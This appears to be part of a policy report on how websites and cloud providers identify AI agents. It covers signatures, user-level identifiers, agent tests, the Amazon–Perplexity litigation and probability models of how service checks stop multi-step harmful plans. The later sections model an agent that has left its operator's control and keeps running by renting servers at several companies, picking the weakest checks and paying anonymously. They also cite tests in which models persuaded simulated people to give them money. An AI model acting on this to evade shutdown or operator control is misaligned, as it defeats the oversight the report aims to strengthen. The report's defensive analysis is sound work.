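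1. The agent's operator, the company that runs it, creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.
2. When the agent sends a request to a website, the operator's system adds a signature, computed from the private key and parts of the request.
3. The website, or Cloudflare on its behalf, uses the public key to check that the signature fits the request.
4. The website decides whether to admit, limit or refuse this operator's agents.

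A small example shows how a website can use a public key to check a signature without being able to produce one. Suppose the public key is the pair 3 and 33, the private key is 7, and the request is the number 4. The operator raises 4 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The website cubes 16, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the request. If somebody attached the same signature to another request, such as 5, the check would fail. Anyone could work out a private key this small, but real keys are far too long for that. Modern systems often use a different formula, but the two keys play the same roles.

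A valid signature shows that the sender had the operator's private key. If Meta signed the requests of its agent Muse, a shop would know that a visitor came from Meta, but not which user had sent it or what that user wanted.

Cloudflare's *The age of agents* says that the infrastructure or remote browser the agent uses adds the signature, so the model doesn't choose whether to sign. If an agent departed from its instructions, its traffic would still be signed as long as it stayed on its operator's platform. AISI could in principle have signed all web traffic leaving its test network, and GitHub would then have known whom to contact. An agent that had moved to a rented server would probably not have had the signing key.

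### From the operator to the user

Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)*, published on November 5, 2026, proposes a way to include the user when identifying an agent. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells Cloudflare's main example, a personal assistant called Ezra who runs errands for four clients. If a bank notices that one client is using Ezra to guess passwords, it can only ban Ezra, which also shuts out the other three. A website that relied on Web Bot Auth alone would have the same problem, because it would recognise the agent but not its users.

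Cloudflare would let websites choose among four levels of identification according to the risk. At the lowest level, the website has no information about the user and can judge only the agent. The second level lets it connect the requests in one session. The third uses a stable identifier to connect the same user's sessions over time. The fourth, meant for high-risk actions, requires an identifier that stays the same everywhere, such as a government ID.

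Cloudflare already offers some customers a tool for the third level, the Hashed User ID, which is a short code presumably computed from the user's account name. A shop can block one code and keep serving everyone else who uses the same agent. This helps against a shopper who keeps disputing genuine purchases. It is less useful against someone who tries stolen passwords on thousands of other people's accounts, because each attempt involves a different account.

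The fourth level could use World ID, a credential from Tools for Humanity, which scans people's irises to establish that each is a distinct human. The company's Agent Kit lets a verified person delegate to an agent, so that a website can tell that the agent is acting for a real person. This could make the campaign of 200,000 false posts much harder. If X allowed one account per verified person, the user would need hundreds of real people instead of hundreds of cheap phone codes. But an iris scan doesn't show whether a verified person has rented out their credential.

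In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, which concern the agent more than its user. An identifier would show a service that it is dealing with an agent, and which one. It could also carry other information, such as who developed the agent. Identifiers would help investigators connect incidents involving the same faulty agent, even if it worked for many people. The information is only as trustworthy as whoever issued the identifier, so a service such as a bank would still have to decide which issuers to believe.

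Cloudflare also wants operators to act when a website reports an abusive user, much as e-mail providers act on reports of spam. It plans to require evidence of such controls before it gives an operator verified status, but has set no date. Rijo (2026) notes in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that the coalition behind the plan has not named its members.

This is probably the most useful part of the plan for stopping harm, because the operator can see the agent's instructions and all its steps. A website could report a strange request to the operator, who could compare it with what the user asked for. But the operator would have to respond before the agent finished.

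### A test that admits agents and stops scripts

Some services want agents as customers but want to keep out simple scripts, which can submit junk at almost no cost. Web Bot Auth can't tell them apart, because a script can also send requests under an operator's signature. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) suggests testing whether a language model is taking part, using a kind of reversed CAPTCHA that a language model should pass and a simple program should fail.

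The service's software generates a small set of facts, writes them into a report of several hundred words and adds a question about it. The software can calculate the correct answer from the original facts without a language model. The visitor sees only the report and the question, so it has to work out which facts matter and what to do with them.

Xu and Li gave the same 100 questions to eight language models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. The models answered 96.5% correctly (772 of 800), with individual scores from 85% to 100%. Two scripts that looked for matching words or simple patterns scored 21% and 4%. A model typically took one to six seconds, and the test used an average of 1,647 tokens (the pieces of text that models process).

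Repeated attempts would weaken the result, as with CAPTCHAs. If attempts are independent, the better script has a 51% chance of passing at least once in three tries and a 91% chance in ten. Xu and Li suggest screening the questions beforehand and discarding any that simple scripts can solve. A script designed for this test might also do better than these two general ones.

The test would hardly restrain a harmful agent, because a harmful agent also contains a language model. Xu and Li acknowledge this and see the benefit as economic, since people running scripts would have to start paying for a model. That cost may be small. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, testing each of 200,000 posts would cost about $329. Testing each of 837 accounts once would cost only $1.38 in total, and an account could go back to using a script after it passed.

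Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents from their behaviour. Twelve people, six kinds of bot and three kinds of agent shopped on a test website, producing 720 visits. Four classifiers, trained on two shopping tasks and tested on the third, were right 95.8% of the time on average, and their only mistakes were mixing up bots and agents. But 24 visits by four people are too few to show how often the classifiers would mistake real customers for software.

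| Proposal | What a service can learn | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Which operator's key signed the request | Which user gave the order, and why |
| Agent identifier | Which agent is acting, with details from the issuer | Whether the details are true, unless it trusts the issuer |
| Hashed User ID | Which requests belong to the same account | Who the account holder is |
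| Agent Kit | That a distinct person stands behind the agent | What that person wants, or whether they rented out the credential |
| Proof-of-Agentness | That a language model probably answered the test | Who runs the model, and for whom |

### Impostors in both directions

*Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two cases that show what signatures could and could not fix. All the figures come from Cequence, which sells bot protection and so gains if customers worry about impostors.

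In the first case, attackers using the name of a popular consumer agent made 414,210 visits to an online marketplace in one week of October 2026. They were trying stolen usernames and passwords, so every visit went to the sign-in page and produced an error. The fake agent made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents that Cequence counted across five industries that week. If the real operator had signed its requests and the marketplace had checked for the signature, the marketplace could have rejected every fake visit immediately.

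In the second, new automated traffic appeared on a large phone company's website the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent. Within three weeks it had grown from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The software signed in, completed multi-factor authentication and reviewed bills while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser. The speed of its switch to a new browser version exposed it. Human customers took about two weeks to update, but about 98% of this traffic switched within 48 hours, as one would expect if a single operator managed all the browsers.

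Web Bot Auth can't detect this second kind of impostor. A missing signature is suspicious when a visitor claims to be Muse, but not when it claims to be a person, because people's browsers don't sign their requests. The visits were apparently harmless, and the phone company let them continue under observation, but a malicious agent could use the same disguise.

The phone company's case also shows why strong authentication may reveal little about agents. The traffic passed the multi-factor check, presumably because real customers had supplied the codes or connected their accounts. The company knew whose account it was serving, but it did not know at first that software was using the account.

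### Amazon against Perplexity

An operator that identifies its agent also makes the agent easier to block. This problem is central to Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, which makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

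Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it on August 4.

The ruling depended on how Comet works. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the assistant runs on the user's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers and that Perplexity was merely helping. It described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

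The court was also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent. But it limited its decision to the meaning of "access" in this case, and noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left it in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On December 1, a federal judge removed parts of the amended suit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity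 Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026).

The August ruling may not protect agents that run in the cloud. Muse controls a browser on a remote computer, so the operator's machines, not the user's, contact the website. A court could decide that the operator is the one accessing it.

Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse in September without waiting for the courts. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said that the agent can't see passwords and that users' details go into secure storage.

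Amazon may have reasons other than security for the block. Perplexity argues that Amazon wants people to see its advertisements, and Amazon objects that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages. If a shop mainly wants to protect its advertising, better identification won't persuade it to admit agents, and may only help it find and block them.

### Blocking, slowing or charging

The Verge reported in October 2026 that other websites were also shutting agents out. According to VirasoroVirtual's summary of that report, *Los sitios web empiezan a cerrarle la puerta a los agentes* (2026), some users said that agents could no longer use Cars.com and Amtrak. Others had trouble completing purchases at Walmart, even though it has a partnership with Meta. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI safety, explained that agents set off websites' defences against scammers and hackers. A presentation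 at the IETF, which develops the internet's technical standards, called agents "guilty by association" for the same reason.

A signature could help with accidental blocks like Walmart's because it lets website operators exempt agents they want to admit, but it can't help where operators have decided to refuse all agents.

Slowing agents down is a milder response. Cequence advises websites to reserve rate limits and extra verification for payments and changes to account control, and to let most other agent traffic through. In its sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85% involved only reading pages or comparing products, so these measures would affect at most about one visit in seven.

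The password attack on the marketplace made about 41 visits a minute. If the marketplace had limited the fake agent to one visit a minute, the attack would have taken 41 weeks, while a real customer's agent could still have signed in. The limit would fail if the attackers spread their visits over many addresses and names.

Cloudflare is also working on MOLE, a protocol that would let websites limit requests without a user-specific identifier. This could suit a website that needs to control the volume of requests but doesn't need to identify its visitors.

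Other companies are creating separate connections for agents. Muse launched with dozens of partners that let it use their services through an agreed connection, and OpenAI's Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Personal AI Agents Like Meta Muse And OpenAI Dots Mean*. With such an agreement, the partner knows who operates the agent without needing a public identification scheme, and has a company to complain to. Elsewhere, the agent uses a browser like any other customer.

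Some services let agents start without the identification they would normally require from a person. In June 2026, Cloudflare introduced temporary accounts, which an agent can use immediately and a human can claim later. *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026) reports that the company announced wallets for agents in August. Declaring an identity is optional. A small charge could discourage scripts that make millions of requests, but it would do little to deter fraud, and it would give investigators little information if the agent paid from an anonymous source.

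### Checking the customers of cloud companies

Identification matters most for an agent that has left its operator's control, because such an agent still needs a computer to run on. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. The companies would have to collect each customer's name, address, e-mail address, phone number, source of payment and network addresses, ensure that foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models.

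The department had not finalized the rule when the Biden administration ended in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the order on which the reporting of AI training was based. The identity checks are based on a different order, which Trump signed in January 2021, so they kept their legal basis.

Such a rule would close part of the gap that AISI's tests exposed, in which models could rent machines but not pass an identity check. To rent an American server, an agent would have to pass that check or steal an account. Renting from a foreign company would probably be easier, because the proposal didn't cover those that sell their own computing power.

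Limiting the checks to foreigners also means that a company must first establish who is foreign, and an agent can claim to be an American customer. If the company accepts this claim without evidence, the rule stops only foreigners who are honest about where they live. The American proposal for telephone companies avoids this weakness by covering every new and renewing customer.

### Privacy and exclusion

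An identifier that helps companies recognise a harmful plan could also let them track users who have done nothing wrong. In the invoice fraud, the three companies could have connected the steps if the agent had used the same identifier at each company. Companies could also use a shared identifier to connect a user's medical appointments, political donations and job applications. Using a different identifier for each service would protect against this, but it would also make it harder for the three companies to connect the steps of the fraud.

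Some anonymous systems try to preserve part of the benefit. Cloudflare is developing Private Access Control Tokens with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A website that already has good evidence that a user is human would issue anonymous tokens, which the user's browser could show to other websites as proof that a human is involved. Websites aren't supposed to be able to use the tokens to identify or track people. The tokens could replace many CAPTCHAs, but investigators couldn't use them to find somebody who had sent a threat.

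People may also be reluctant to let agents use their identities. Biometric Update cites a survey by Signicat, an identity company, in which only 15% of 4,050 European consumers said they would trust AI to use their digital identity.

Strict identity requirements would exclude many honest people too. World ID has about 40 million users, and Tools for Humanity has verified nearly 20 million of them in person, or roughly one person in 400 worldwide. A website that required this verification from everyone would turn away nearly all its customers. Government IDs are far more common, but not everyone has one that a foreign website can check.

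Small developers face a similar problem. Anyone can create a pair of keys, so a signature alone gives a website little reason to trust an unknown operator. Somebody has to decide which operators are trustworthy, and for many websites this will be Cloudflare. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signatures but objects to Cloudflare having this role. Operators have to apply to Cloudflare, comply with its policy and generate enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes those whose traffic stops. Meta can easily meet these requirements, but a student with a new agent may never do so.

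Agents like OpenClaw, which run on their owner's computer, fit the scheme least well. They may have no operator to sign their requests or answer complaints. Their owner could create a key, but a malicious owner could replace it after each complaint.

### What if malicious agents don't identify themselves?

One objection is that a malicious agent will not sign its requests, or will pose as a person. Bryan Becker, who wrote Cloudflare's proposal, makes a related point in arguing that well-behaved agents should get more access. If websites refuse them, he warns, "another agent will come along that just doesn't follow the rules", and users will switch to it.

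Identification could still be useful despite this objection, because a missing signature could become a warning sign. Suppose that malicious agents never sign, while a fraction a of honest agents do. A malicious agent is then 1 ÷ (1 − a) times as likely as an honest one to arrive without a signature. If only 10% of honest agents sign, this ratio is 1.1, and a missing signature is almost no evidence that an agent is malicious. If 90% sign, the ratio is 10, and a missing signature is about as informative as one of the weak signals in the invoice example.

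But this works only if the website can tell that the visitor is an agent. If the agent passes for a person, the website has to compare it with all honest visitors, most of whom may be people who never sign. If half of honest visitors are people, then half of honest visitors arrive without a signature even if every honest agent signs, so the ratio can't exceed 2. A website could also require people to prove they are human, which would reduce privacy and convenience, or it could get better at detecting disguised agents.

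Bot detection is unreliable. Cequence found that about 82% of the traffic in a wave of 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at one consumer brand scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. These were password attacks, so the figure may not apply to agents that shop or post. But if disguised agents get through that often, an operator that cares only about access has little reason to sign its agents unless websites admit signed agents even more often.

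Websites could strengthen the incentive to sign by giving signed agents higher rate limits and fewer CAPTCHAs. Honest operators would then gain from signing, leaving less unsigned traffic, which would be easier to examine. Cloudflare itself points out, however, that whether a visitor is a bot or a human doesn't determine whether it is wanted. A malicious user might respond by joining a respectable operator's service, where the requests carry a valid signature. The website would then depend on the operator to notice the harmful plan.

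## How do the checks add up over a plan with several steps?

A harmful plan often needs services from more than one company. In the invoice fraud, for example, an agent that starts without any logins needs an e-mail account, a code-hosting account for the invented supplier's web page, a calling account and a bank account to receive the money. The fraud fails if the agent lacks even one of these accounts.

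Suppose the agent has a 0.3 chance of passing the checks at each company and gets one try at each. Like all the probabilities in this model, the 0.3 is illustrative. The chance of passing all four is 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, or 0.8%, so the checks would together stop more than 99% of such plans. This assumes that the agent has only one company to try at each step, which is rarely true.

### Five companies for every step

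Safety engineers study such problems with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a guide for NASA, gives the example of a pipe with two valves in a row. Water can reach the far end by mistake only if both valves let it through. The checks on the invoice fraud are like four valves in a row, and each extra company offering the same service adds a pipe around one valve.

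If the agent can try five companies at each step, and the companies decide independently, it fails a step only when all five refuse it. It passes a step with probability 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832 and completes the four-step plan with probability 0.832⁴ = 0.48. The checks are as strict as before, but they now stop only about half of the plans.

Companies could recover the lost protection by sharing signals. If a refusal by one company always meant refusal by all five, the agent's chance would return to 0.8%, the same as with a single company. In practice, companies share signals in only some cases, so the table shows what happens if the five companies all make the same decision at some steps and decide independently at others.

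| Chance that the companies decide as one at a given step | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 48% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 0.8% |

A single step without substitutes also greatly lowers the chance of success. If the agent can try five companies for three of the steps but only one for the fourth, its chance of completing all four is 0.832³ × 0.3 = 0.17.

E-mail spam had a step like this. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam in late 2010 and placed more than 100 orders with the advertised shops. One registrar had registered almost 40% of the shops' domain names, but a spammer could easily switch to another, since there were about 900 accredited registrars and a name could cost less than a dollar. Web hosting was just as easy to replace.

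Banks were much harder to replace. Three of them handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study, and opening a new merchant account took days or weeks. The researchers kept ordering for another four months and found only one new bank. They suggested that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the banks involved, since the issuers could update a list of these banks faster than the sellers could find new ones.

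Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing the three banks would not end spam, because spammers had recovered from earlier setbacks and much spam did not directly sell anything. The invoice fraud probably depends on a bank account, since a firm would find it odd if a supplier asked to be paid in cryptocurrency. A campaign of false posts has no paying customers, so this bottleneck doesn't affect it.

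### What if an attempt can end the plan?

So far a refusal has cost the agent nothing except one of its options. Now suppose that it can keep trying at each step, but that every attempt carries some risk of ending the whole plan. An attempt passes with probability p and ends the plan with probability c. Otherwise the agent tries again under the same conditions. If s is its chance of eventually passing the step, then

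s = p + (1 − p − c)s, which gives s = p ÷ (p + c)

The table uses p = 0.3 and four steps.

| Chance that an attempt ends the plan (c) | Chance of passing one step | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 32% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 6% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8% |

In the top row, the checks only delay the agent, which eventually succeeds no matter how often they block it. In the bottom row, any failed attempt ends the plan, so the result is the same as if the agent had one try per step.

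Ending the plan requires stopping the agent itself, as AISI's staff did by shutting down every run within an hour of their alert. When a service closes one account or rejects one sign-up, the agent usually just tries again. Most checks by outside services therefore lower p but have little effect on c, unless the service also tells somebody who can switch the agent off.

Detection also has to improve as agents do, because the chance of completing the plan depends only on the ratio of c to p. If a better agent passes 60% of attempts and c stays at 0.3, that chance rises from 6% to 20%. Even if every failed attempt ended the plan, this agent would succeed 13% of the time.

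### Testing the assumptions

The model multiplies the steps' probabilities, which is correct only if the steps are independent. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) write in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that claims of independent failure are hard to justify and "rarely (if ever) correct". They cite experiments in which programs that separate teams wrote for the same job tended to fail together.

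The NASA handbook shows how much shared causes of failure can matter. In its example, three parts each fail once in 1,000 uses. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion uses. If 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, they fail together about once in 100,000 uses, or 10,000 times as often.

A stolen identity could be such a common cause for an agent, because documents that satisfy one company may satisfy the next. Suppose there is a 10% chance that whatever gets the agent past the first check also gets it past the other three. The chance of completing the original four-step plan, with one try per step, then rises from 0.8% to 3.7%. Dependence between steps therefore helps the agent, but it hurts when the agent is trying alternative companies for the same step, as when those companies share refusals.

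Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for two detectors that examine the same attack. The chance that both miss it is

Q₁Q₂ + covariance

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the detectors' average chances of missing an attack, and the covariance is high if both tend to miss the same ones. Suppose half of all abusive sign-ups come from software alone and half use accounts that a person opened for sale. A CAPTCHA misses 10% of the first kind and 50% of the second, so it misses 30% on average. A second check with the same strengths would leave 13% undetected by either. A check with the opposite strengths, which also misses 30% on average, would leave only 5%. A service that already has a CAPTCHA should therefore prefer a second check that works on purchased accounts, even if it is slightly worse on average.

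Some services also limit retries. With p = 0.3 and c = 0.1, the plan succeeds 12% of the time if each step allows three attempts, compared with 32% if attempts are unlimited.

Skill also varies between agents and between checks. If half of agents pass each check with probability 0.5 and the other half with probability 0.1, the average is still 0.3. But with one try per step, 3.1% of four-step plans succeed, compared with 0.8% if every agent had a probability of 0.3. Nearly all the successful plans come from the better agents, so an estimate based on the average pass rate can miss most of the danger.

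Retries don't help when the chance of passing a check is zero. UK AISI used a modified fault tree to break down what an AI system would need in order to spread by itself, then tested the parts separately. It considers failure on a necessary part, such as the identity check that every model failed, to be good evidence that a system probably can't spread by itself. But it doesn't claim that a system that passes every part could carry out the whole plan.

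The hardest assumption to correct is that the plan stays the same. Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that methods developed for engineered systems are generally unjustified for terrorism, because terrorists can research their options before choosing. An AI agent may likewise look for the company with the weakest checks. Suppose five companies let the agent through with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. An agent that picks one at random for each of four steps and tries once succeeds 0.8% of the time. An agent that knows which company is weakest and uses it for every step succeeds 6% of the time, or 12.5% if it can also redesign the plan to need one fewer step.

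Littlewood and Strigini defend using probabilities to analyse deliberate attacks, because the attacker is uncertain about the defences and the defender about the attacker. They accept that the numbers may be educated guesses, and see most of their value in comparing designs. NASA's experience also supports caution about single figures. Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation gave such a low chance of returning astronauts safely from the moon that it discouraged NASA from numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. Six of the seven attempted landings succeeded. The 0.8% figure for the invoice fraud deserves no more trust than that calculation, but it is still useful to know that, over a wide range of inputs, substitutes and free retries weaken the checks, while shared refusals and detection strengthen them.

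### One act: the threatening call

A bomb threat by phone takes only one step, so the agent doesn't face a series of checks that would lower its chance of success. An agent without an account has a 30% chance of placing the call through one calling service and an 83% chance if it can try five. Once the call connects, detection comes too late to prevent the harm.

Identity verification before the first call matters most when an agent has no account. If the agent already has its user's approved account, only screening the message itself could still prevent the threat, and the model's developer is best placed to do that.

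Tracing may deter a student who orders a threat from their own account, but it can't deter the student in Zittrain's example, who never asked for a threat, or someone who uses a hijacked account and expects the trace to lead only to the account's owner.

### Volume: 200,000 false posts

A campaign of false posts needs many successes of the same kind, which gives detection far more chances. With 50 posts a day per account and a fifth of the accounts suspended daily, the campaign needed 837 accounts. Suppose each attempt to open one succeeds with probability 0.3, and has a chance of only 0.001 of exposing the whole network and ending the campaign. The chance of opening all 837 is then

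(0.3 ÷ 0.301)⁸³⁷ = 0.06

With a limit of 2,400 posts a day, the campaign needed only 18 accounts, and the same formula gives 0.94. The strict rate limit therefore has most of its effect indirectly, by forcing the user to open so many accounts that a very small risk per account adds up.

Abuse screening that links accounts to one another matters most, because a user whose accounts are found and suspended one by one can replace them for about ten cents each in phone codes. The formula may exaggerate the protection, because a user who loses the whole network of accounts halfway through a campaign has already published many of the posts, and may start again with new devices and addresses.

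Tracing could deter a marketing firm that sells false posts if the police in its country would act on the evidence. It would not deter people employed by a government to run a campaign it ordered, because they might face no risk of arrest at home even if investigators published their names.

### Lasting presence: rented servers

An agent needs continued access to a computer to keep running. If it rents a single server, and the provider has a 10% chance of finding and closing that server each month, the agent's chance of still running after a year is 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28.

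An agent is much more likely to survive if it keeps copies at several companies. If it runs on three servers at independent companies and replaces any it loses at the end of each month, it disappears only if all three companies close its servers in the same month. The chance of that is 0.1% a month, so the agent has about a 99% chance of surviving the year. If one closure in ten leads all three companies to act together, its chance falls to about 88%, and if every closure does, it falls back to 28%. Sharing signals is valuable here too, but it has to work nearly every time.

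Payment checks probably matter most for this kind of harm, because server rent is due every month while a company may verify a customer's identity only once. Cutting off the agent's money would affect all its copies at once, even if nobody had found the servers. But banks were a bottleneck for spam because shops had to accept ordinary customers' cards, whereas an agent only has to make payments and may be able to use cryptocurrency. In UK AISI's tests, models also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. A payment check will therefore be weak unless nearly all providers require payments that can be traced to a verified person.

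If the agent has left its operator's control, tracing may deter no one, because nobody ordered it to rent the servers. Tracing is still more useful here than after a phone call, because the harm continues while investigators search, and finding the servers could help stop it.
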